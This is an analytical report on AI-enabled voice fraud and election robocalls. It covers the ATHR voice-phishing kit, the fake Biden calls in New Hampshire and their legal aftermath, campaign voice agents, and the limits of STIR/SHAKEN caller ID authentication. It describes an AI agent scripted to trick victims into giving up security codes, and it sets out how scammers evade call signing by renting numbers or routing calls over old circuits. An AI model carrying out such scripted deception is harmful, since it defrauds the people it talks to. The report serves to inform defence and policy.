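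By April 2026 criminals could buy an AI voice agent built for fraud. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a kit sold in criminal networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. The buyer sends an email that looks like a security alert from a company such as Google or Coinbase and gives only a phone number. When the victim calls, an AI agent can answer and follow a ten-part script about suspicious activity on the account, at the end of which it asks for a six-digit security code. Meanwhile, a fake login page captures the victim's password.

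Because the victim places the call, ATHR's buyers do not need to fake a caller ID or get past a spam filter on the victim's phone. They also do not need trained callers, although the kit allows human operators to take calls.

ATHR is good evidence that somebody has turned the technology into a criminal product, but weak evidence of how much harm it does. A screenshot of its dashboard showed 243 interactions and 12 active sessions, but those numbers don't show how many people spoke to the agent or how many lost money. Another reason for caution is that Abnormal AI sells email security and recommends its own type of product as the best defence. Police could find out how well the agent performs if they seized a buyer's account, because ATHR keeps transcripts and recordings of its calls.

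### Numbers from companies that sell protection

Security companies publish many of the more alarming statistics, which often measure something other than AI fraud. For example, *The Phisher Is Calling*, from the anti-phishing training company PhishingBox, repeats a finding by the security software company CrowdStrike that voice phishing rose by 442% between the first and second halves of 2024. That figure includes calls made by humans, so it can't show that synthetic voices caused the rise. It also doesn't indicate scale, since an increase from 10 incidents to 54 would produce about the same percentage.

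McAfee, which sells antivirus software, surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries in 2023 and announced that one in four had experienced an AI voice scam. That figure combines the 10% who said it had happened to them with the 15% who said it had happened to someone they knew. Counting acquaintances inflates the result, because one victim with ten friends can produce eleven positive answers. In Gallup's survey, about 1% of adults described a scam in 2025 that had cost their household money and that they believed involved AI. The two surveys asked different questions, since Gallup counted only successful scams in a single year.

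McAfee is also the source of the claim that three seconds of audio can produce an "85% match" to a speaker's voice. The company got this figure from its own tests of cloning tools, which measured what the tools can do and don't show how often criminals use them.

Truecaller, whose app identifies and blocks unwanted calls, commissioned a survey of 1,614 US adults in 2026 with the research company Centiment. *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (Lindberg, 2026) presents the results as confirmation that AI scams are now an everyday reality. A poll can measure how many people fear AI scam calls or believe they have received one, but it can't establish that the voices were synthetic, because respondents usually don't know.

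Organisations with nothing to sell can make the same unsupported inference. The title of the National Consumers League's *Top Ten Scams Report* refers to a surge in "AI-powered fraud", but its data are 1,376 consumer complaints. The league's spokesman links the rise in phishing to AI by citing "widespread evidence" that scammers use such tools. In the complaints, the web overtook the phone as the main way scammers reach people.

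Gallup's survey also had sponsors with a stake in the subject, including JPMorganChase, AT&T, Meta and Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. It is still the best of these surveys because Gallup drew on a random panel, published its main questions and warned that victims may not be able to detect AI.

### People in call centres

Evidence of human labour in the scam industry is much firmer. According to the FBI, organised gangs in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficking victims to do the work. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to these scams in 2025, eight times the losses in all AI-tagged complaints. FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis* summarises a congressional estimate of up to 150 large scam centres in Burma, Laos and Cambodia, with as many as 300,000 trafficked workers.

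Workers in these centres usually find victims through texts, social media or dating apps and then move to a messaging service, so the centres' activity is not a direct measure of phone fraud. The centres also use AI. The FBI describes investment scammers who use it to generate thousands of different conversations, and a trafficked worker could speak through voice-changing software.

Some phone scams need people to turn up in person. In about 725 complaints in 2025, couriers collected cash or gold from victims, many of whom believed they were dealing with tech support or the government. The losses came to $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. A voice agent could make the first call in such a scheme, but a person would still have to collect the cash or gold.

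Officials blame both AI and foreign call centres, though there is far more evidence for the role of foreign call centres. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson telling a Senate hearing, "We cannot overstate how big an overseas problem this is for us".

Cheap labour may explain why agents have not yet replaced these workers. In the cost example above, a caller paid $3 an hour still made more per conversation than an agent, and a gang that pays its workers little or nothing has even less reason to switch. Agents should appeal more to small groups that can't run a compound full of callers, and a single criminal could afford ATHR's price of $4,000.

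## How have synthetic voices been used in election calls?

In January 2024, thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire received a recorded message that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. This is the best-known election call in a synthetic voice, and the evidence for it is much better than for most suspected voice-cloning frauds. The man who ordered the message and the man who made it both admitted what they had done, and investigators had their emails, but a jury acquitted the man who ordered it. Campaigns have also used synthetic voices openly and on a far larger scale, and so far there is little sign that a deceptive call has changed an election.

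### The New Hampshire calls

Steve Kramer, the political consultant who organised the calls, had done some work for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger for the Democratic nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement, and Kramer has always said he acted alone.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the scheme from emails, text messages and an interview with Kramer. On Friday 19 January, four days before the primary, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, for a Sunday-night robocall to perhaps 25,000 numbers. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance. NHPR's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* identifies the acquaintance as Paul Carpenter, a street magician from Louisiana. Carpenter used software from ElevenLabs to make two versions, which he sent back 76 minutes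 later, and Kramer's father paid him $150.

The imitation Biden complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to vote in the Republican primary, and used one of Biden's favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey". It then urged listeners to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

The caller ID showed the personal mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Sullivan was helping to run a campaign to get voters to write in Biden, who was not on the ballot. Kramer found her number in federal campaign filings. He told investigators that he wanted a New Hampshire number because people were more likely to answer it. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a sentence telling people to call the same number to stop further calls. Sullivan received a call at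 about 6:17 on Sunday evening, two minutes after the robocalls were due to start, and ten more unfamiliar callers had phoned her by about eight.

Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening. Nobody knows how many people listened. Some calls went to answering machines, and Kramer spoke of sending the message to 5,000 people.

The operation took about 34 hours from script to last call. A good impressionist could have made the same recording, but cloning made it quick and cheap. The spoofed phone number did at least as much as the cloned voice to make the calls believable.

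Kramer says the calls were a warning about AI, and at his trial he called them "my one good deed this year". This is consistent with what he told investigators, that he had picked Sullivan partly for her media contacts because he knew she would "blow it up". But other evidence doesn't fit his claim well. When the story broke on Monday, he sent Carpenter a link to an article with the message "shhhhhhh". Carpenter also says that Kramer asked him to delete their emails and told him nobody could trace a spoofed call. Kramer came forward five weeks after the calls, three days after Carpenter had named him on NBC News, whereas a person staging a public warning would not normally wait for someone else to reveal it.

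### A fine for the phone number, not the voice

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which prohibits knowingly displaying misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC didn't have to prove that anyone had believed the message or stayed home, because intent is enough. It found that Kramer intended to defraud voters and to harm Sullivan, whom he had expected to receive the complaints.

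The FCC calculated the fine from a base of $1,000 per call, which it doubled because the conduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful. It applied the $2,000 rate to the 3,000 calls its staff had individually checked, for a total of $6 million. The same rate for all 9,581 calls would have come to $19.2 million.

Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC did not accuse Kramer of breaking the main robocall law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). His offence was displaying a false number, and the FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of his intent and a reason for a heavier penalty. If he had displayed his own number, this fine would have had no legal basis, even with the same recording.

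### An acquittal on admitted facts

New Hampshire also prosecuted him. *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges* (Ramer and Swenson, 2024) reported 26 charges across four counties. At his trial in June 2025, he faced 22 charges, including eleven felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison. The other eleven were lesser counts of impersonating a candidate.

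Kramer told the jury that he had arranged the calls but argued that the state's laws did not cover them. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early spot in the primary calendar, and the state had voted early anyway. Kramer said this made the primary a meaningless straw poll, so the voter suppression law did not apply. On the other charge, his lawyers argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary and the recording did not include his name.

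The jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Ramer (2025) writes in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that jurors "apparently agreed" with these arguments, but reports no explanation from the jurors. They may instead have accepted that he meant the calls as a warning. The straw-poll argument was not clearly strong, because the party had later dropped its threat to exclude the state's delegates from its convention.

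### The voters' lawsuit

Three voters and the League of Women Voters had meanwhile sued Kramer and the companies that carried the calls. The companies settled. Kramer never appeared in court, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, in which the court treats the factual claims against an absent defendant as admitted.

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable on all four claims, under the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and two state laws on political messages. The acquittal did not prevent this because the civil claims were brought under different laws, and a civil plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

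Each voter was entitled to $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the state laws, and the court tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters had realised that the caller was not Biden and had gone on to vote, but these laws set a fixed sum for each violation, so a person can win without proving a loss. At $7,500 for each of the 9,581 calls, the total would have been about $72 million, but only three voters sued.

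A judge adopted the recommendation on 21 November 2025 and banned Kramer from running similar calls anywhere in the country. The League of Women Voters called the ruling a "critical precedent", which seems too strong because nobody argued the other side and the court assumed without deciding that private citizens may sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. Other federal courts disagree on that point.

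### Has Kramer paid anything?

As of December 2025, Kramer was refusing to pay either the $6 million or the $22,500 he owed the three voters, according to Insurance Journal (2025). "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he said of the lawsuit.

He may have less to fear from the larger sum. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines because the fines are not binding by themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that someone who refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins, with a jury if the defendant wants one, and that the FCC's own findings carry no weight at that trial. No interest builds up in the meantime. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, which in Kramer's case would run out in September 2029. A second jury might be less sympathetic, however,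 because the straw-poll argument would be little help against the charge that he meant to harm Sullivan by using her number.

When the FCC announced the fine, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned future offenders that "we will find you and you will pay". The authorities found Kramer through phone company records, the man who made the recording talked to the press, and Kramer confessed, so the cloned voice did not keep him anonymous, as people often worry it will. Better tracing or a perfect detector of synthetic speech would not have changed the verdict, because it depended on what the law covered and perhaps on what he had intended.

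Legislators can fix part of that problem. A law against using an imitated voice to mislead people about voting could cover any public vote and any real person, not just declared candidates. Several states have passed laws on faked audio and video of candidates, but a law that protects only "candidates" could leave the same gap.

The case still had consequences for Kramer, who was arrested, posted $10,000 bail and went through a trial that could have put him in prison for decades. If he makes similar calls again, he could be punished for defying a court order, and prosecutors would not need to argue about the status of a primary. One acquittal after a very unusual primary is a poor guide to what the next jury would do. But anyone tempted to copy him can see that the criminal charges failed and that two years later he had paid nothing.

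The companies were easier to hold to account. Lingo Telecom, the originating provider for some of the calls, agreed to pay the FCC $1 million. Free Speech For People's *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters' Robocall Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Voice Broadcasting and its sister company, Life Corporation, accepted a court-approved settlement with the voters. A phone company can't ignore the FCC as easily as a consultant can, because it needs the regulator's goodwill and other carriers' cooperation to stay in business.

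### Fakes online and authorised clones

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a recording spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. It came out during the legal pre-election silence, when parties and media had little room to respond. The case involved no phone calls, so controls on phone networks would have made no difference, although it often appears beside New Hampshire in lists of AI election calls.

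Indian politicians made lawful use of cloned voices on a large scale in the 2024 general election. They had their own voices cloned so that they could appear to call voters personally, sometimes greeting them by name. *Wired* reported an industry estimate of more than 50 million such calls in the two months before voting began, over 5,000 times as many as Kramer's. The politicians had consented, so a voice company that checked for consent would have had no reason to refuse the work. But a voter who believed that the politician had called personally was mistaken, even if the politician would have endorsed every word.

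The third use is a campaign agent that holds a conversation and discloses that it is a machine. The company Civox built one called Ashley, which phoned voters for a Democratic congressional candidate in Pennsylvania in late 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* notes that Civox chose to give Ashley a robotic voice and have it disclose that it was artificial. Most of the people interviewed for the article doubted that such voluntary restraint would last once somebody else had succeeded with a deception.

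According to The Nation (2024), Civox's chief executive, Ilya Mouzykantskii, forecast in December 2023 that the company would make tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of the year and six figures soon afterwards. But more than two years later, a Republican operative still described agents that phone voters to persuade them as something for the future, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), though this is only one person's view of one party.

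### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI agents to communicate with voters before the US midterm elections of November 2026, but the better-documented examples are text messages rather than calls. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political, a company that runs such agents, said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The partner said 5% to 10% of people replied, and 10% to 20% of those exchanged ten or more messages. In late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) still described the practice as an experiment, used mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

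The law may be one reason campaigns preferred text. US rules restrict artificial-voice calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) opposed a request by the advocacy group Club for Growth to lift that restriction for political calls.

An honest campaign's agent can still mislead people. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that agents may give false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. A candidate can approve every word of a recorded message in advance, but not the replies an agent generates during a call.

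There is much less evidence about deceptive calls. In October 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were using AI to imitate the voices of candidates and campaigns. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) describes the schemes in the warning, which included fake investment pools that supposedly paid out if a candidate won, and texts or emails linking to bogus voter registration pages. The criminals wanted money and personal data rather than votes, and Markovic gives no example of an actual call.

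No deceptive call comparable to New Hampshire's seems to have come to light from the midterms or from elections elsewhere in 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the vote was only a month ago, and Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) cautioned that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not be known until 2027 or later. Calls are also harder to monitor than adverts or online videos, because they reach people one at a time and often leave no recording. Kramer's call was discovered quickly because he gave recipients the phone number of a party official, who reported him the next morning, but a more discreet caller would have been more likely to escape detection.

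A more reliable way to find mass recordings in candidates' voices would be to search the robocall recordings collected by companies that block such calls. The FCC's file on Kramer includes a profile of his calls from one of these companies, YouMail.

### Did any of these calls change votes?

Kramer denied that he had kept anyone from voting and pointed out that Biden won easily. Biden's lead over Phillips was more than 50,000 votes, over five times the number of calls, so the calls could not have changed the winner, though they could still have kept some people from voting.

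Kramer's calls probably had a tiny effect on turnout. The political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber reviewed field experiments in which campaigns phoned randomly chosen voters and then checked official records of who had voted. Ordinary prerecorded calls had little or no effect on turnout. The comparison is imperfect, because a false message from a trusted president might do more than a routine reminder. If one in a thousand of Kramer's calls had kept somebody at home, they would have prevented about ten votes, or 96 if the rate had been one in a hundred.

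Nobody seems to have measured whether Kramer's calls affected turnout. A researcher with his call list could use voting records to compare turnout among the people he phoned with turnout among similar Democrats he didn't. The three voters who sued don't show the effect either way, because people who recognize a fake and are angry enough to sue are not typical.

Election results don't show what effect a fake had, because nobody knows how the same election would have gone without it. Progressive Slovakia finished second in 2023 after leading in some polls, and some commentators blamed a fake recording. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin that spread online showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won by a landslide.

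The Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* recalls that 2024 opened with predictions of America's first "AI election", in which voters would be overwhelmed by fakes. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes such fears as part of a "cycle of technology panics" and argues that they distract from larger threats, such as rules and practices that stop people from voting. The sceptics have so far been right about phone calls. The most notorious case involved fewer than 10,000 calls and had no visible effect on the result, and in India politicians themselves authorised the huge volume of calls that used their cloned voices.

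Their case is weaker for calls in which the voice can respond to the listener. A voice agent could answer a listener who asked why voting in January should prevent voting in November, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the answer could persuade without being true. No one has yet documented how well a deceptive voice agent works on the phone in an election.

Such calls also take time and money to correct. Sullivan left dinner on the Sunday evening and spent the time until the primary correcting the message for as many people as she could, and the League of Women Voters diverted staff and money to do the same. In a smaller contest, there might be no one to do that work. A loss of 96 votes, though negligible in a presidential primary, is enough to decide many local elections.

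## Does authenticating caller ID stop these calls?

Authenticating caller ID makes it easier to find the company that let a call into the network, but it does not stop fraudulent calls. Large US phone companies had been digitally signing caller ID for two and a half years when Steve Kramer's fake Biden calls displayed Kathy Sullivan's phone number in January 2024. In the signing system, STIR/SHAKEN, the originating provider gives a call a grade, which is meant to show the receiving carrier how much the provider knows about the caller's right to the displayed number. At least 3,978 of Kramer's calls carried the highest grade. Many calls still arrive without a signature, some companies give false grades, and a scammer who rents a number can legitimately get the highest grade.

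### How a phone company signs a call

STIR/SHAKEN combines two sets of technical standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's rules, produced STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited). Two industry bodies added SHAKEN (Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs), which tells phone companies how to implement STIR. Congress made signing calls compulsory in the TRACED Act of 2019, and the FCC set a deadline of 30 June 2021 for large providers, with more time for many small ones. Canada followed five months later. In 2024, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, decided against adopting the system.

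The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes the procedure. For the clinic that rings its patients, it would work like this:

1. The clinic's phone company, as originating provider, receives the call and the number to display. It considers what it knows about the clinic and the number, and chooses a grade called an attestation level: A, B or C.
2. It creates a short token containing the displayed number, the patient's number, the time and the grade. It signs the token with a private cryptographic key that nobody else holds.
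3. It puts the token into the SIP message that sets up the call, along with the web address of its certificate. The token then travels with the call through any carriers in between.
4. The patient's carrier fetches the certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it, and uses the public key inside to test the signature. If somebody has changed the displayed number on the way, the test fails. The patient's number and the time are there so that nobody can copy a genuine token onto a different call.
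5. The patient's carrier decides what to do. Carriers usually feed the grade into filtering software along with other evidence, such as calling patterns and complaints, and the software blocks the call, labels it or lets it through.

To sign calls, a company needs a certificate. It qualifies for one by having a revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company code and an entry in the FCC's database of providers with plans against robocalls. Nobody has to check that it is a genuine business. More than 1,900 companies took part in the signing system in 2025, according to the *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) from STI-GA, the authority that governs it. The FCC's database listed 10,872 voice providers in April 2026. Those outside the signing system include resellers that don't control any network equipment and rely on a larger company to sign their calls.

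### What the grades mean

The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which opened its case against Lingo Telecom, gives the industry's definitions.

| Grade | What the signing provider asserts |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based phone network, it has a direct, authenticated relationship with the customer and can identify them, and it has established a verified association between the customer and the displayed number |
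| B (partial) | It meets the first two conditions but has not established a verified association with the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with whoever originated the call, for example because the call came through an international gateway |

A provider may also give a C if it can't meet the conditions for an A or a B.

A signature authenticates the number but carries no information about whether the voice is synthetic, who is speaking or what the call is for. The provider's customer may even be a company that places calls for other people. If Kramer had rented a New Hampshire number from Lingo in his own name, Lingo could have given calls with the same recording an A-level attestation without breaking the signing rules.

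Lower grades often have innocent causes, so a carrier that blocked every call graded below an A would cut off many legitimate callers. A business that displays its switchboard number on a line from another phone company may get a B, because that company didn't assign the number. Convo, which relays calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might get a C and that carriers could then block them or mark them as spam.

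### How Lingo came to sign the fake Biden calls

Kramer, who was not Lingo's customer, had hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of its sister company, Life Corporation. Life, which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as a longtime Lingo customer, sent the calls to Lingo. The FCC objected that Lingo had no evidence connecting Life with Sullivan's number. It did not dispute that Lingo had put the calls onto the network or that Lingo knew Life.

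Lingo gave every call from Life an A-level attestation based on a one-page tick-box form dated 2 July 2021, two days after the FCC's deadline for signing calls. In the form, which Lingo had drafted, Life certified that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with the numbers used for its calls. The FCC found no sign that Lingo had any procedure for checking whether the form was reliable or for reviewing it later.

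Lingo also gave two different explanations for the A grade. In February 2024 it told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently signed" the calls with an A. In March it claimed to have verified ownership of the number through its contract with Life. The FCC never settled which account was true, because signing the calls with an A broke its rules either way.

Lingo's records showed 3,978 of these calls. The FCC verified 2,000 of them and proposed a fine of $1,000 for each, or $2 million in total. Shortly before the FCC published its case, Lingo disclosed that it had given an A to 13,235 calls from Life that displayed Sullivan's number, which is more than the 9,581 calls in Life's account of the campaign. The FCC had no time to check the new figure, so it left the figure out.

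An accurate grade might not have stopped the calls. According to the FCC, the false A made other carriers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious, which is plausible because filters use the grade. But the FCC's evidence doesn't fully support its further claim that proper checks by Lingo would have "likely discovered the hoax". A check would have shown that Life had no right to the number. Lingo could then have questioned Life, or given the calls a B and sent them on. A B would have indicated to the receiving carriers only that Lingo had not verified the number, which is true of many ordinary business calls.

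Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, half the proposed fine. Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M* reports that Lingo agreed to give a call an A-level attestation only when it had itself supplied the displayed number to the caller. Lingo also had to write a compliance plan and hire a senior manager who understood STIR/SHAKEN, according to CyberScoop.

The restriction on A grades would have kept Kramer's calls from getting an A, since Sullivan's number had not come from Lingo. It is stricter than the industry standard, which lets a provider accept other evidence that a customer may use a number, such as a business agreement. Honest customers who bring a number from another company therefore can't get an A at Lingo, but a fraudster can still get one by renting a number from Lingo.

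### How many calls arrive with a signature?

TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. The figures cover calls these companies received from other providers. The table compares the latest figures, from *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), with those in the company's reports for September 2025 and January, March and April 2026.

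| Month | Calls that arrived signed | Share of A grades given by the "top ten" robocall signers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 38.0% | 89.4% |
| January 2026 | 44.9% | 87.7% |
| March 2026 | 42.7% | 89.8% |
| April 2026 | 42.3% | 63.8% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% | 71% |

The August figure is the highest TransNexus has recorded, 12.5 percentage points above April's, and TransNexus doesn't explain the jump. Only 33.8% of all calls arrived with an A grade, while 5.7% had a B and 8.0% a C. That leaves about 7% of calls that count as signed but aren't listed under any grade.

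The figures depend heavily on which carriers are in the sample. TNS, which sells robocall filtering to phone companies, reported that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between small ones. According to TNS (2024), the share for the largest carriers was already 85% in 2023, so most of the shortfall in signing is now among smaller carriers. Both TransNexus and TNS have a commercial interest in showing that carriers need to do more.

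The last column of the table needs to be read with care. TransNexus picks the ten companies with the highest percentage of robocalls among the calls they sign, so some may be quite small. The list can change from month to month, which may be why the share of A grades fell by 26 points between March and April. The column also covers all the calls these companies signed, including any that were not robocalls.

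Across all providers, calls with an A are still less likely to be robocalls than calls with a B or C. In August, TransNexus classed 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. Combining these rates with the number of calls at each grade shows that calls with an A made up 71% of graded calls but only about 39% of the robocalls among them. A filter can therefore count an A slightly in a call's favour, but if it let every such call through, it would miss about two in five of the graded robocalls, some of which would be lawful.

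### Signatures that disappear on the way

The token travels inside a SIP message, which older phone circuits based on time-division multiplexing (TDM) cannot carry. Many carriers still hand calls to each other over these circuits. If a call crosses even one, it loses its token, and every later carrier receives an unsigned call, even if the rest of the route runs over the internet.

This can happen unintentionally, because carriers often choose the cheapest route for a call, and that route may include an old link. When the FCC asked for comments on how well signing worked, eight respondents blamed the older lines and five mentioned false A grades, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. *INCOMPAS CCA Joint Comments Stir Shaken Triennial Review* (2025), a filing by two telecoms trade associations, also argues that these lines undermine the system.

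The older lines would explain why the share of calls arriving signed in TransNexus's data fell from 49% to 38% between October 2024 and September 2025, even though more companies were joining the system. TNS found that signed calls between smaller carriers also fell, by about 25% in 2024, according to Telecompetitor's *Top Tier Carriers Strengthening Robocall Mitigation with Signed Traffic Success*.

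Some of the loss may be deliberate. A group including ACA International, which represents debt collectors, told the FCC that scammers route calls over old links to strip out the signatures. The monthly statistics can't show how often this happens, because a call that lost its signature through cheap routing looks the same as one whose carrier removed it on purpose. The tactic makes sense, though, because an unsigned scam call would hardly have stood out in August 2026, when 45% of calls in the TransNexus sample had no signature.

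The FCC's rules only partly solve this problem. If the originating provider passes on an unsigned call, the next carrier must sign it before sending it on over the internet. That carrier doesn't know the caller, so it can give only a C-level attestation, and another old link further along would remove the new token too. One fix is to send the token separately over the internet and let the receiving carrier match it to the call. In April 2025 the FCC proposed requiring carriers with older lines to adopt some form of authentication, and the proposal was still pending in May 2026.

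### Companies that grade their own customers

The originating carrier chooses the call's grade, and the caller is its paying customer. Numeracle, which sells caller-verification services, complained to the FCC that originating carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". The industry standard also lets each provider decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number, and the main safeguard is the provider's reputation.

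Some of the clearest evidence of false grades comes from TNS, which looked at calls that displayed invalid numbers. No customer can have a right to use an invalid number, so any A on such a call must be wrong. In the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their invalid-number calls, while other carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs. The FCC quotes these figures, which come from TNS's own data, but doesn't say how many calls they are based on.

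The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. The problem may be smaller than this suggests, because a B does not certify that the caller has the right to use the number, and the combined figure does not show how many calls had a false A. Numeracle claims that 48% of illegal calls carry an A, but some of those callers will have rented their numbers, so their grades would be correct.

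An originating provider can give a false grade without being dishonest, because it often lacks the information it needs. The customer may bring a number that another company assigned. Or the customer may be a reseller whose own customer is another reseller, so the provider doesn't know who is making the call. Both problems occurred in New Hampshire, where the number had not come from Lingo and there were two companies between Lingo and Kramer.

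ZipDX, a telecoms company that campaigns against robocalls, gave the FCC evidence that providers may also choose too low a grade when they want carriers further along to pay less attention to a call.

### Callers with a right to their number

Scammers could still easily get around caller ID authentication even if the whole phone network ran over the internet and every call were graded correctly. A phone company that assigns a number to a customer it can identify meets all three conditions for an A, even if the customer has lied about what the calls are for. The operator of an autonomous agent like ViKing could rent a number and display it, so would not need to fake one.

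Renting numbers also makes it harder to judge a number by its history. The operation that used 474.8 million numbers, most of them for a single call, could have had every call correctly signed and still left filters with little history to check. The FCC (2025) acknowledged in December that bad actors were using internet phone companies with access to numbers to evade both signing and call tracing.

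Complaints to the FCC are consistent with callers shifting from faking numbers to renting them. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025) shows that complaints about spoofed caller ID fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, from 57,075 to 29,180, while complaints about unwanted sales calls fell by 25%, from 97,677 to 73,028. From 2023 to 2024, spoofing complaints fell by 8% while sales-call complaints rose by 26%.

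That is what one would expect if signing had discouraged spoofing more than it reduced the calls themselves. The evidence is only suggestive, because one complaint can count in several categories and most people can't tell a spoofed number from a rented one. People may also have become less likely to report spoofing.

Some scams work better with a fake number than with a rented one. A scammer posing as a bank's fraud department is more convincing if the bank's real number appears on the screen, so accurate grades could make that scam harder. They would help much less against a scammer posing as a kidnapper, who doesn't need a familiar number, or against the ATHR kit, whose victims place the call themselves.

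### Signing as a way to trace calls

Defenders of STIR/SHAKEN reply that its critics are applying the wrong test. INCOMPAS and CCA point out that the FCC's first review of the system, in 2022, assessed whether it authenticated caller ID, not whether illegal calls had fallen. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* cites the original standard's aims that a signature should identify the company that put a call onto the network, in a way the company can't later deny, and let other carriers assess that company's reputation over time.

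This is a good reply as far as it goes. Lingo's A was false, but the signature on the calls was still Lingo's.

To trace an unsigned call, investigators ask the receiving carrier which company handed it the call, then ask that company the same question, and so on back to the source. A valid signature lets them skip most of these steps. The Industry Traceback Group, an industry consortium, traces calls under the FCC's oversight. By 31 January 2024, ten days after the fake Biden calls, it had identified Lingo as the originating provider for some of them, though the FCC's account doesn't show how much the signatures helped.

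In 65% of the group's tracebacks in 2025, the originating provider had signed the call. In the other 35%, investigators had no signature from the company they were looking for. In about 1,000 tracebacks, a company further along the route had given the call an A or a B, although only the originating provider may give those grades. In some cases the company that signed had not carried the call, so its signature would have led investigators to the wrong company.

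Only about 75 of more than 1,000 tracebacks, or less than 8%, involved a spoofed number with an A grade. This suggests that most of the suspect callers either managed without an A or had a right to their numbers. Some of the false grades resulted from hacking, as about 45 tracebacks led to spoofed calls with an A from a hacked calling platform. The group investigates a selection of suspect calls, so none of these figures describes illegal calls as a whole.

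Other evidence suggests that illegal calls come from few enough sources to deal with. ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. The share of tracebacks that ended abroad also fell, from about half in 2020 to less than a tenth in 2025. This may not mean that US authorities can now reach most of the companies responsible, because providers report their own location and some have registered with the FCC under stolen identities. Tracebacks also identified 30 or more new providers in an average month, and it takes time for a new company to acquire a bad reputation.

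Tracing a call to its source does little good if the company responsible can carry on as before. The governance authority can revoke a provider's right to sign calls, and has done so when the FCC has acted against a company. It has also handled complaints about false grades, but says the providers involved fixed the problems and kept or regained their right to sign. By May 2026, when the FCC proposed stricter grading and tougher policing of providers, the authority had told FCC staff that it had permanently removed providers on its own initiative only for failing to pay their fees or to supply the revenue figures used to calculate them.

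## Can phone companies be made to turn away fraudulent callers?

The FCC can force US phone companies to refuse every call from a particular company. Since January 2025 it has removed more than 1,400 entries from the list of companies whose calls others may accept. But most of those removals were for incomplete paperwork, and there is little evidence on whether fraudulent calls fell as a result.

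Gatekeeping means deciding whether a phone company or its customer may use the network at all, whereas signing attaches information to a call. Gatekeeping applies equally to human callers, recordings and voice agents, because nobody has to judge whether the voice is synthetic.

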